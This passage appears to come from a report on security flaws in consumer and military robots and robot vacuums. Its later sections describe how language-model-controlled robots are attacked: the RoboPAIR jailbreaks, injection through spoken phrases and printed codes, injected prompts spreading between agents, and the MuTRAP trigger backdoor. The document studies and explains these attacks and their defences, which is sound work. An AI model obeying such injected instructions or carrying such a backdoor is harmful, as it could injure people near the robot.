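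More flaws have followed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 27 February, warns that an attacker can obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware updates and use it to alter an update that a robot would still accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product Unitree was selling, although no way to get such an update onto a robot without its owner noticing had been publicly documented. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It affects versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, which have lower numbers than the February release, so owners who had installed that release should not be exposed.

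### UniBLEed and the key in the cloud

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1. By this time each robot had its own Bluetooth key, a clear improvement on one key shared by all robots. A G1 would give an encrypted copy of its key to any nearby device, but only Unitree's back end could decrypt that copy. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that this is safe in theory.

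The back end decrypted the key for anyone logged in to a Unitree account, which was free to open, without checking whether the account belonged to the robot's owner. With the key, a stranger within Bluetooth range could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions and exploit a memory error in them to gain root access on the computer that controls its walking. Laflamme called the attack UniBLEed.

He used a second flaw to make it work reliably. The G1's chatbot accepts files of background knowledge but did not properly check where on the robot it was saving them. Someone already on the robot's network could gain root access with this flaw alone.

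According to Laflamme, an intruder with root access could spy through the robot's cameras and microphones, replace its onboard AI models, interfere with its movement and switch off collision detection. He says the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), enough to injure a child if it walked into one.

The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report. Unitree paid him $5,000 on 6 August, according to his page as quoted by Paganini, and he published on 27 August. Because the check is in the back end, it protected every robot at once, as Kia's fix had protected every car. It does not stop someone who obtained a robot's key before the fix, or whose own account controls the robot, such as a colleague in the same laboratory.

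Fixing the errors in the robot itself required new firmware. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not tested it.

VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists only the G1 EDU, the version for research and teaching, with firmware up to 1.5.2. Paganini goes beyond this evidence in writing that the attack works on any G1 within Bluetooth range. The Hacker News points out that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed whether its other robots have the same flaws.

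### The Vision 60 and its missing login

The Vision 60 is a rugged four-legged robot from the American company Ghost Robotics. Armed forces and security teams use it, so an intruder might gain more from it than from a university's robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Exploiting any of them requires access to the robot's local network.

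| Missing protection | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|
| A login for the control page | Live video, steering, sensor settings and operating commands, including the emergency stop |
| A proper check on who joins a session | Live video and partial control, unnoticed by the operator |
| Cryptographic proof that messages are genuine and unaltered | The ability to cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control |

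The last of these may be the most dangerous, because a human operator is the usual safeguard when a robot goes wrong. The second is better suited to spying on a patrol. Even the open emergency stop is a risk, because a burglar could get past a guard robot just by halting it.

Nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had described three other flaws, in older software. The most serious was that the robot and its control tablet exchanged commands without encryption or any proof of identity. An attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the tablet and take full control of the robot. The robot accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and 4G, and INCIBE rates this flaw as exploitable from beyond the local network. As with the Jeep, an attack over 4G would depend largely on whether the mobile carrier lets strangers' devices reach the robot.

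INCIBE knew of no fix for the 2026 flaws when it published them, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still reported none on 4 December 2026. Ghost Robotics may have given its military customers a fix without announcing it, but other owners have no public fix to install. They can keep strangers off the robot's Wi-Fi, which all three attacks depend on. INCIBE records no attacks that used these flaws.

### Could infected robots form a botnet?

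A botnet is a group of compromised devices that one attacker controls. Makris spoke of "an army of robots", and Recorded Future writes that infected robots form "physical botnets". For a botnet to form over Bluetooth, each infected robot would have to find others nearby that run vulnerable software.

Researchers have shown infections spreading between robots only on a very small scale. Laflamme passed UniBLEed from one G1 to another in the same room. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a demonstration at a security conference in Shanghai in late 2025. A G1 on stage struck a mannequin on the head after a spoken command, and the attack then spread to other robots nearby. Both cases are good evidence that the method works. But the researchers had chosen the robots and where they stood, so the results give little idea of how far an infection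 would travel among robots belonging to different owners.

The distances involved suggest that it would not travel far. Bluetooth Low Energy typically reaches 10 to 30 metres indoors and perhaps 100 metres in the open. Suppose that robots stand still and are scattered at random. Simulations of such patterns show that a chain of infections soon runs out unless each robot has, on average, about 4.5 vulnerable robots within range. With a range of 30 metres:

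- area within range of one robot: π × 0.03² ≈ 0.0028 km²
- robots needed: 4.5 ÷ 0.0028 ≈ 1,600 per km²

| Bluetooth range | Robots needed per km² if all are vulnerable | If half have the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 14,000 | 29,000 |
| 30 metres | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 100 metres | 140 | 290 |

It is very unlikely that any city has 1,600 Unitree robots per square kilometre, so a Bluetooth infection could not spread across one today. But robots are clustered rather than scattered at random. Paganini mentions warehouses, laboratories and campuses where dozens may work close together, and one infected robot there could be enough to infect all the rest. Something would then have to carry the infection to the next site, for instance a robot that someone had rented, resold or sent for repair.

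The robots would also need similar software. According to GCVE, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. UniPwn worked on both. UniBLEed may work on far fewer firmware versions, because attacks that exploit memory errors often need adjusting for each one, and VulnCheck rates this attack as complex to carry out. Even the simpler attack on the Go2's messaging failed on the first newer version that Laflamme tried. A worm would spread most easily in an organisation that bought twenty robots together and never updated them.

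UniPwn was also a better basis for a worm because an infected robot already had the keys to all the others. UniBLEed, as Laflamme demonstrated it, needed Unitree's back end to decrypt a new key for each victim, so Unitree could interrupt the spread there. According to The Hacker News, Laflamme said the ownership check breaks the sequence he had tested.

Official ratings leave it unclear how easily UniPwn could spread. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assesses whether attackers could automate the use of a flaw, which a worm requires. It decided they could for a flaw recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-60017* (2025), but four days later decided they could not for the closely related flaw in GCVE's main UniPwn entry, which is in the same Wi-Fi software.

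An attacker who wanted to take over many robots would probably do better to go through the maker's servers. At the hacker association CCC's congress in Germany at the end of 2025, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. According to the congress programme, they could use it to take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attacker would not have to be near any of the robots, however far apart they were. But the maker can usually fix a flaw like this for all its robots at once, as Kia and Subaru did with their cars.

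There are no confirmed attacks on these robots outside research and demonstrations. The security company Rescana found no sign that criminals or state-backed groups had used the UniBLEed flaws, and it attributes all known use to researchers, despite titling its alert *Critical Active Exploitation Alert Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Vulnerabilities*. In late October 2026, a statistical forecast in GCVE's UniPwn entry gave a 2.7 per cent chance that someone would try to exploit that flaw within 30 days. That is low, but higher than for about 86 per cent of the flaws the forecast covers.

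Few owners can inspect the software on their robot or the traffic it sends. Owners would notice if it attacked someone or walked out of the building, but an intruder who only wanted to listen would leave it working normally. The lack of reports is therefore better evidence against sabotage than against spying.

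## Home robots commanded through the maker's cloud: Shark and DJI

Owners can use a phone to control a robot vacuum while they are away from home. Home routers normally block connections from outside, so the robot opens a connection to its maker's servers and keeps it open to receive orders. Someone who can misuse those servers does not have to be near the robot, unlike in the Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots. In 2026, two people separately found that their own vacuums' credentials also worked on strangers' machines. One vacuum was made by the American appliance company SharkNinja and the other by the Chinese drone maker DJI.

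### How a message broker works

The robot connects to a message broker, a server that sorts messages into labelled channels called topics. A topic's label normally contains one robot's serial number. When the owner taps a button, the app or the back end publishes the order to that robot's command topic, and the broker sends a copy to the robot, which has subscribed to the topic. The robot publishes its position and battery level to another topic, which the app follows. The back end also stores each robot's latest settings and orders, and a robot that was switched off collects them when it reconnects.

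Shark and DJI both use a messaging standard called MQTT, which two engineers designed in 1999 to monitor oil pipelines over costly satellite links. Its messages are tiny and idle connections use few resources, so one broker service can handle a million machines. Shark's vacuums averaged about seven messages each in a day, based on figures from CyberInsider (2026).

A maker's own servers need to follow the whole fleet, so MQTT lets a subscriber use a wildcard, which covers many topics at once. Nobody else should have that power over other people's robots. The broker therefore needs rules roughly like these:

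| Who is connecting | May send | May receive |
|---|---|---|
| A robot | Its own status | Its own commands |
| An owner's app | Commands to the owner's robots | Status of the owner's robots |
| The maker's servers | Commands to any robot | Status of any robot |

Authentication checks who is connecting to a system, and authorisation limits what they may do. A hotel guest's key card can be genuine, but it still should not open the room next door. Encryption does not help here, because it protects messages only on their way to and from the broker, which delivers them in readable form to everyone it allows to subscribe. Unitree's cloud key service also lacked authorisation, since it decrypted a robot's key for anyone with an account.

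### One Shark vacuum commanding another

Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) describes how a researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and used a debugging connection to extract its certificate, the digital credential that proves its identity. SharkNinja runs its broker on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The broker recognised the certificate as a Shark vacuum's but did not restrict it to that vacuum's topics, so anyone who held it could read other customers' messages and send commands to their vacuums. The attack worked only within one AWS region, a group of data centres that Amazon keeps isolated from the others.

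Besides cleaning orders, the vacuums accepted short commands from the cloud that ran directly on their operating system with root access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. With cleaning orders alone, an intruder could have done little more than start the vacuums.

tokay0 tested the attack with two vacuums of different models, both his own. Using the first one's certificate, he sent the second a command that gave him remote control of it. He then watched live video from its camera, and CyberInsider reports that he could also steer. The vacuums he tested stored a map of the home and an unencrypted Wi-Fi password. This is strong evidence, because the commands went through SharkNinja's real servers and worked on a different model, and he did not have to enter a stranger's home to show it.

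An intruder with root access to the vacuum doesn't need the Wi-Fi password to try to reach the family's other devices, because the vacuum is already on the home network. But a stolen password keeps working for anyone within range of the house until the owner changes it, and SharkNinja cannot fix that.

An attacker had to take apart only one vacuum, bought from a shop, so this step would not have protected customers for long. Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests products for the security company Finite State, comments on the weaknesses in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). He says the poor protection inside the vacuum, the broad permissions and the command feature might each have looked minor, but together they could let an attacker go from compromising one robot to compromising a whole fleet. A maker that tests its robots and its cloud separately could easily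 miss this combined risk.

### What the count of 674,000 means

tokay0 also watched the traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours:

- 1,517,605 different Shark serial numbers appeared
- 673,816 of those vacuums, or 44 per cent, gave a reply linked to the command feature

tokay0 ran commands only on his own vacuums, so the second figure does not count hacked machines. A reply suggests that a vacuum has the feature but does not prove that a stranger's command would have worked. Accounts differ on how he got the replies. Tom's Hardware reports that the vacuums answered a "command probe", which implies that he sent them something, while Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) describes him only as observing. Neither account describes him taking over anyone else's machine.

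More vacuums could have been at risk, since he watched only one region for one day and would have missed any that were switched off or connected elsewhere. It is also unclear which countries the vacuums were in because, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., the research does not list the countries the region served.

According to Malwarebytes, tokay0 wrote that it was even harder to find out which vacuums had certificates that could command others. An older one he examined had stricter permissions, so its certificate could not be used to attack other vacuums, but those permissions would not have protected it from attack. One badly restricted certificate was enough to send commands to every vacuum in the region, so the number of such certificates hardly affected the danger. An attacker also needed the victims' serial numbers, which were available in the traffic.

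SharkNinja was slow to fix the flaw, taking 141 days by tokay0's account. He reported it on 1 March, and the company acknowledged his report on 12 March. On 27 April it told him that it was reviewing the flaw, and on 3 July it promised to give him a completion date by 10 July, but he never received one. He published on 13 July, leaving out the code that would have let others repeat the attack, and he records the flaw as fixed seven days later, on 20 July. The company may have been close to finishing anyway, but the timing suggests that publicity helped.

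SharkNinja could make the repair by narrowing permissions in its own AWS account, without new firmware. Some caution was reasonable, because a mistake in the new permissions could have cut off a million working vacuums, but that risk hardly justifies taking four and a half months.

There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", but its statement does not mention the feature that runs commands with root access. If that feature remains, anyone who gains control of the company's servers could still use it against the whole fleet.

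### DJI's vacuums and an AI coding assistant

Sammy Azdoufal, head of AI at a company that manages holiday properties, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DroneXL (2026) reports that he used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. He then built his own app, which logged in with the token that identified his vacuum. DJI's message broker did not restrict which topics a client could access, so he also gained access to other people's vacuums.

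He could watch live video, listen through the microphones, and see floor plans of strangers' homes and internet addresses that showed roughly where those people lived. According to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026), he did not need a security PIN. He could also steer the vacuums, because they accepted his commands as if they came from the operator.

Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, had Azdoufal try this on a Romo at a colleague's house. According to Hollister's report, as republished by Digitpatrox, both men had already told DJI about the problem, so the company had blocked access to the steering, camera and microphone by then. The test therefore could not confirm the most serious claims, but DJI's response supports them, because the company would not have needed to block access that did not exist.

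DJI issued automatic patches, according to *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026), and says it had fixed the PIN flaw by late February. The company confirmed paying a researcher $30,000 for a single discovery but did not name the researcher. Azdoufal showed The Verge the email about the payment.

Reports differ on the number of machines. TechSpot gives about 6,700 devices in 24 countries, which DroneXL rounds up to 7,000. Several thousand portable power stations used the same servers and bring the total to more than 10,000. A post on X, which Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) reproduces, wrongly described all of these as robots with cameras and microphones. As with Shark, the totals count the machines he could reach, whether or not he looked into the homes they were in.

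| | Shark | DJI Romo |
|---|---|---|
| Credential used | Certificate extracted from a dismantled vacuum | Token of the finder's own vacuum |
| Vacuums counted | 1,517,605 in one region, 673,816 with the telltale reply | About 6,700 in 24 countries |
| Most serious access | Any command, with root access | Camera, microphone and steering |
| Time to fix | 141 days | A few weeks |

Azdoufal says he did not "crack" or "brute force" anything, and he is right that no technical barrier stood in his way. His access could still have been illegal, because computer-crime laws in many countries depend on whether access was permitted, not on how difficult it was.

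The AI assistant took over the tedious work of figuring out an undocumented system, which had been the slowest part of the Jeep project. It did not defeat any protection on DJI's servers. Popular Science warns that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. That is plausible, but Azdoufal is a weak example. He works in AI, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, calls him a software engineer, so he might well have managed without the assistant. His case does show that someone can now stumble on a serious flaw while building a toy. When examining a maker's servers takes so little effort, many more people will do it, and not all of them will report what they find.

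### A database of robot flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the American hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the results of the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
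| All those assessed | An attacker can work over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robots only | An attacker can work over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robots only | Someone has confirmed a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robots only | The flaw could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's own judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws require an attacker to touch the hardware. Another 229 presumably require the attacker to already have some access to the machine's software, such as an ordinary user account.

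The 79 per cent figure is the easiest to misread, because Modern Robotics & A.I. presents it as a finding about robots. In fact, 879 of the 1,134 records concern drones, AI software or other things the group does not class as robot-specific. Much AI software runs on servers that an attacker would never expect to physically touch. The 65.5 per cent figure is better evidence about robots. It is also more worrying, because a flaw that needs neither a login nor a careless user is the easiest kind to exploit on many machines.

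Even so, 65.5 per cent is a share of published flaws, which are not a random sample of all flaws. Researchers choose robots they can afford, such as Unitree's, and prefer flaws that can be exploited remotely, because those are more serious and attract more attention. Suppose robots had 100 flaws that could be exploited remotely and 100 that required physical access, and researchers published 40 of the remote flaws and 10 of the others. Then 80 per cent of the published flaws would allow remote attack, although the true share was half.

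Flaws in a maker's cloud may be missing from public databases, which rely heavily on CVE numbers, the standard labels for known flaws. According to tokay0, SharkNinja questioned whether his discovery deserved one. It had none when he published. A single entry can also represent a laboratory robot with a few dozen owners or a million vacuums, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many machines are at risk.

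Fixes have been confirmed for 50 per cent of robot flaws, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may also have been fixed, since some makers repair their products without announcing it and nobody may have checked. But the gap is too wide to dismiss. It probably exists partly because a software developer can publish a correction the same day, while a robot maker may have to test new firmware on several models and then persuade owners to install it.

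The group's partner, the security company VicOne, also has an interest in the subject, because it benefits when robot makers worry about security. VicOne helped build the database, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., and its researchers organise the group's hacking events, according to a listing on CTFtime. This is a reason to treat the count of 81 flaws with possible safety effects as an estimate until others have repeated the assessment, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

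### What AI changes for attackers

Azdoufal used his assistant on a single maker's servers. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a series of steps on its own, could let an attacker check the servers of many small makers for the same mistake. That work would once have been too dull and slow to be worth doing for a few thousand vacuum cleaners.

Customers can do little to protect themselves, because they cannot correct permissions in the maker's cloud. Before the fix, Shark owners could only disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi or turn off remote control, as Malwarebytes advised. They would have lost the app's remote functions, but owners can generally still start a robot vacuum with a button on the machine.

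AI can also help makers find missing permission checks. These are logic bugs, mistakes that make software do the wrong thing without crashing, and older automated tools are poor at finding them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic's security researchers reported on 2 December that their Claude models had found 11 of 21 known historical logic bugs when given the code without hints. The models also found new ones, including a flaw in Apple's macOS that let any user of a Mac take full control of it. A maker can give the model its complete server code and permission rules, while an outsider usually has to infer them from how the server responds, but this advantage helps only if the maker searches first.

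### Permissions for each device, and repairs in the cloud

SharkNinja could have used a single rule to restrict each of a million vacuums to its own topics. The rule would contain a placeholder for the identity in a device's certificate, which the broker would fill in whenever a device connected. An attacker who extracted a vacuum's certificate could then control only that vacuum.

A maker can test the rule as tokay0 did, by trying to command one customer's vacuum with the credentials from another customer's vacuum. Shuttleworth recommends checking that every device has its own identity and that each identity can reach only what it needs. Makers can also remove features that run arbitrary commands and keep less information on the robot and in the cloud, so that an intruder finds less to use.

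SharkNinja's repair reached every customer at once, as Kia's and Subaru's had. Flaws in the robot itself last longer, because owners who miss a warning may keep using a vulnerable vacuum for years. Vacuum Wars notes that CISA has warned of flaws in two Eufy vacuums with firmware older than version 1.6.4, and Eufy recommends that owners update.

Fixing a flaw on the maker's servers prevents new break-ins but does not remove software that an intruder has already planted on a robot. It also works only if the maker is still in business and willing to act. These limits help explain the interest, reported by Tom's Hardware, in vacuums that work entirely offline and never send maps or video to the maker. Their owners cannot control them remotely, and the maker cannot fix a flaw in them through its servers.

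## Robots that take orders from a language model

An intruder could command a stranger's Shark vacuum only with a credential and a server that failed to restrict its use. Some robots now take orders in ordinary language, and someone may be able to misdirect them with only a spoken sentence or a printed sign.

Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, demonstrated its four-legged robot Spot picking up shoes and drinks cans in a living room. Engineers would usually program every step of such a job. According to the company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, the robot was instead directed by Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text.

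The software on a robot that takes orders from a language model turns speech into text and sends it to the model with camera images and a list of available actions. In 2024, the list for Unitree's Go2 had 24 entries. The model picks an action, such as walking forward or taking a picture, and conventional control software moves the legs. The robot then sends new images, and the model picks again. Many robots use a model that runs on a distant server.

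### Orders and surroundings in one stream

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data, so the words on a sign cannot normally control a camera that photographs it. UniPwn worked because Unitree's software did not maintain this separation when it read a Wi-Fi password. A language model has no such separation. It receives the maker's standing instructions, the owner's request, a stranger's remark and the words on a poster as parts of one input. Developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the input proves who wrote each part. Unitree could remove UniPwn by correcting its code, whereas training only makes a model less likely to follow the wrong person's instructions.

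*AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists six channels through which an attacker can reach the language model: typed text, text in camera images, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's stored memory and messages from other AI agents. In a jailbreak, someone who can already give the robot orders persuades the model to break its own rules. Prompt injection requires no account or permission, because an outsider gets instructions into something the model reads.

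### RoboPAIR and the first jailbroken robots

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes RoboPAIR, a program that automates jailbreaks. One language model writes a request, a second scores how harmful the reply is, and a third checks whether the robot could carry it out. The first model then uses the scores to improve its request, for up to ten rounds. The successful requests often presented the task as a scene in a film or a game.

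The team, from the University of Pennsylvania, tried seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, five times each:

| System | What the attacker could see | Plain harmful orders that worked | With RoboPAIR | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, Nvidia's self-driving model | Everything | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | A dangerous written plan |
| Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, with GPT-4o | The design and the model's instructions | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot acted on the request |
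| Unitree Go2, with GPT-3.5 | Only the robot's responses | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 | The robot physically did it |

The Dolphins result is the weakest of the three because the model only wrote plans for recorded video clips, and no car moved. The Go2 result is the strongest because a robot on sale to the public carried out the requests that the researchers read into Unitree's phone app.

Robey and colleagues hardly needed RoboPAIR, because simply rewording a refused order usually worked. When they repeated the order without the details that made it sound harmful, the three systems complied in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 attempts. They conclude that robots are harder to make safe than chatbots because the same action, such as walking forward, can be harmless or dangerous depending on whether someone is in the way.

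That is true, but it also makes the success rates look worse than they are. An owner can already make a Go2 walk a metre and sit down with the handheld controller, so a jailbreak gives them few new powers. It matters more when the person speaking is not the owner, or when the model can reach functions that it should not control. The researchers got the Go2's model to switch off one such function, obstacle avoidance, after which the robot would walk into anything in its path.

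The team shared its findings with all three makers before publication. None replied to requests for comment, according to Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old, but later work gives little reason to think that the problem has been solved in newer models. At the end of 2025, the researchers who presented Unitree's cloud flaw at CCC's congress also showed that a single sentence to a Unitree humanoid's language model could be the first step to root access. A larger model is not necessarily safer. In one test, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 followed injected instructions in every run, while the much smaller Llama 3 ignored the most direct ones.

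### Words and signs: the Black Hat demonstration

In August 2026, at the security conference Black Hat USA, a team called BT6 demonstrated what it calls kinetic prompt injection. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the team used a Unitree Go2 robot dog with two recent Google models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. BT6 reached the models only through the robot's standard camera and microphone, without stealing passwords or changing the firmware.

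In one experiment, the system could choose more aggressive behaviour after people spoke phrases near the robot. The team compared the robot's behaviour before, during and after the speech. In another experiment, the robot's camera picked up a printed code containing an instruction to find a person by their footwear, run up to them and jump. Antipov writes that the robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

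His headline goes further and says that the robot attacked a person. The demonstration is good evidence that a recent model can mistake a picture for an order, but he gives no number of trials or success rate, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The Go2's own assistant used an OpenAI model in 2024, so BT6 probably connected the Gemini models itself. If so, the result may not hold for a Go2 as sold.

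BT6 describes three kinds of failure. An outside instruction can make the robot move in ways that conflict with its task or break its safety rules. Planted context can replace the operator as the source of commands. Earlier input can also make the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders. The third failure may be the most dangerous in practice, since an operator who sees a robot misbehave will probably first tell it to stop.

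The team also examined the Go2's firmware and found a built-in skill whose name refers to attacking people, though the name alone does not show what the skill does. More seriously, a command could still switch off obstacle avoidance, two years after Robey and colleagues reported the same weakness to Unitree.

UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie. The study found that misleading text placed by an attacker on signs, posters or other objects could hijack the decisions of autonomous systems. A single sign can affect every machine that passes it. The risk depends on whether a language model helps control the driving or flying. Software that only classifies road signs can misread one, but it will not follow a sentence written on it.

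An attacker may also want to keep the robot from doing its job. *AuthGuard-R* points to attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. These attacks are hard to prevent by changing the model's instructions, because a robot that ignores a stranger's false warning about a fire will also ignore a true one.

Injected text can also spread from one robot to another. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested a system in which several robot agents, each run by a language model, work together. An instruction planted in one agent's input could reach others because the agents share parts of their prompts. The damage depended on how the prompts were composed and which agent the attacker chose. This kind of infection spreads through the messages that robots must exchange to cooperate, rather than over Bluetooth as some worms do.

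### A tampered model: the Binghamton study

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the model in advance. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, such as a rare word in a request. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) built one for robots at Binghamton University and described it in *MuTRAP*. The first version of the paper dates from April 2025, and the press covered the work in autumn 2026.

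Robot companies often adapt a general model to a particular job, such as kitchen work, by training a small set of extra numbers that accompany each request. The general model stays unchanged on its server. The Binghamton attacker tampers only with the extra numbers, and must either supply the training examples or run the training. The attacker does not need to touch the robot, but someone must later get the trigger word into a request.

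The researchers trained seven openly available models on 5,000 household examples and planted two triggers in each. They tested the models on VirtualHome, a collection of 2,821 household activities. With a trigger present, the attack scored between 97.3 and 100 per cent. Without one, at least 99.4 per cent of the output was free of the planted harmful steps.

The attack score gives partial credit. The planted plan had three steps (find a knife, pick it up, cut a hand), and a model earned a third of a point for each. The lowest score still leaves little room for failure:

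- points lost at a score of 97.3 per cent: 2.7 per cent
- least that an incomplete plan can lose: one third of its points
- largest possible share of incomplete plans: 2.7 ÷ ⅓ ≈ 8 per cent

At least 92 per cent of the plans therefore contained all three steps.

An owner would have trouble noticing the backdoor. When the researchers ran ordinary plans for six chores in a simulator, the tampered models succeeded slightly more often on average than the clean ones. But a careless choice of triggers would reveal the backdoor. When the researchers planted ten triggers picked by hand, unrelated words set off the attack up to 71.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for ten triggers chosen by an optimisation method.

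Al Nahian and colleagues also put a tampered planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger, the robot used a toy knife to attack a toy hand. They do not say how many times they tried this, so the test shows only that a robot can carry out such a plan.

The high scores come from household plans and from small models of at most about 8 billion parameters. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as models that help engineers develop robots, but the team tested no closed models. Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not let customers attach extra numbers of this kind.

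The route is still realistic. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the Binghamton researchers, says in Van Wonderen's article that many robotics companies do not train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) note that attackers could distribute tampered models through open repositories, where developers download models for free. An altered update could also deliver a tampered model. The flaw in Unitree's update protection (CVE-2026-1442 in the US National Vulnerability Database) would allow this if an attacker could get the update onto the robot.

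### Interference with the link to a remote model

When the model runs on a server, an attacker may also be able to alter the traffic between the robot and the server. Altering the images the robot sends could hide a person from the model. An attacker who can alter the model's replies can choose the robot's next action without having to deceive the model. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of these attacks, warns that models rely on accurate sensor data, which attackers can corrupt before the model processes it.

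Encryption prevents such changes if the robot also checks that it is talking to the right server. The size and timing of encrypted messages can still reveal something about a conversation with a chatbot. Encryption also does not prevent outages. A robot that loses contact with its model should finish or abandon its current movement safely, which it can do only if the software for balance and braking runs on board.

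Attacks through a robot's network links have received less attention than jailbreaks, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, which analyzes the whole Go2 system, including its phone app and cloud connection. Neither Robey's team nor Al Nahian's altered traffic between a robot and its model in their experiments. BT6 did report weaknesses in the Go2's links, including a way to forge messages during a wireless update.

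### Safety controllers that nobody can talk to

The most dependable defence against physical injury is a safety controller, a separate program or chip between the model and the motors. It reads the distance sensors directly and enforces fixed limits on speed, force and how close the robot may come to a person. The model can send movement commands but cannot change the limits. The controller accepts no text, so an attacker cannot manipulate it with written instructions. Factories have long used safety controllers for robot arms.

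A speed limit is crude but effective, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. A Go2 weighs about 15 kg and can run at about 3.5 metres a second:

- at full speed: ½ × 15 × 3.5² ≈ 92 joules
- at 1 metre a second: ½ × 15 × 1² = 7.5 joules

The Go2's obstacle avoidance was useless as a safeguard because the model could switch it off. The Jackal was better designed in this respect, since its model could not bypass the lower-level controls. RoboPAIR still succeeded on every attempt, probably because tasks such as blocking an emergency exit require only movements that the robot is normally allowed to make. *AuthGuard-R* calls the wider problem "safety-compliant mission hijacking", in which a robot could, for example, carry a parcel to a thief while staying within every limit on speed and force.

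Preventing this requires checking the robot's plan as well as its movements. RoboGuard, from the Pennsylvania group, uses a protected language model to turn general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. Conventional logic then removes any steps in the plan that break these rules. Its developers reported in 2025 that it cut the share of unsafe plans a robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. The protected model must be kept out of an attacker's reach, because otherwise the attacker could target the rules.

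The Binghamton group tried using a second language model as a judge. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, took 750 harmless household plans and hid harmful steps in copies of them. They then compared a judge that read the whole plan at once with one that checked each step and kept track of the changing room:

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were correct, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were correct, step by step |
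|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

Checking each step made these three judges flag harmless actions, such as a robot approaching a bin or throwing away a clean towel. The method helped three weaker judges, two of which had caught only about half the harmful plans when they read each plan as a whole. All the judges had the most trouble detecting when a robot discarded something valuable, such as keys or a phone, because throwing things away is a normal chore.

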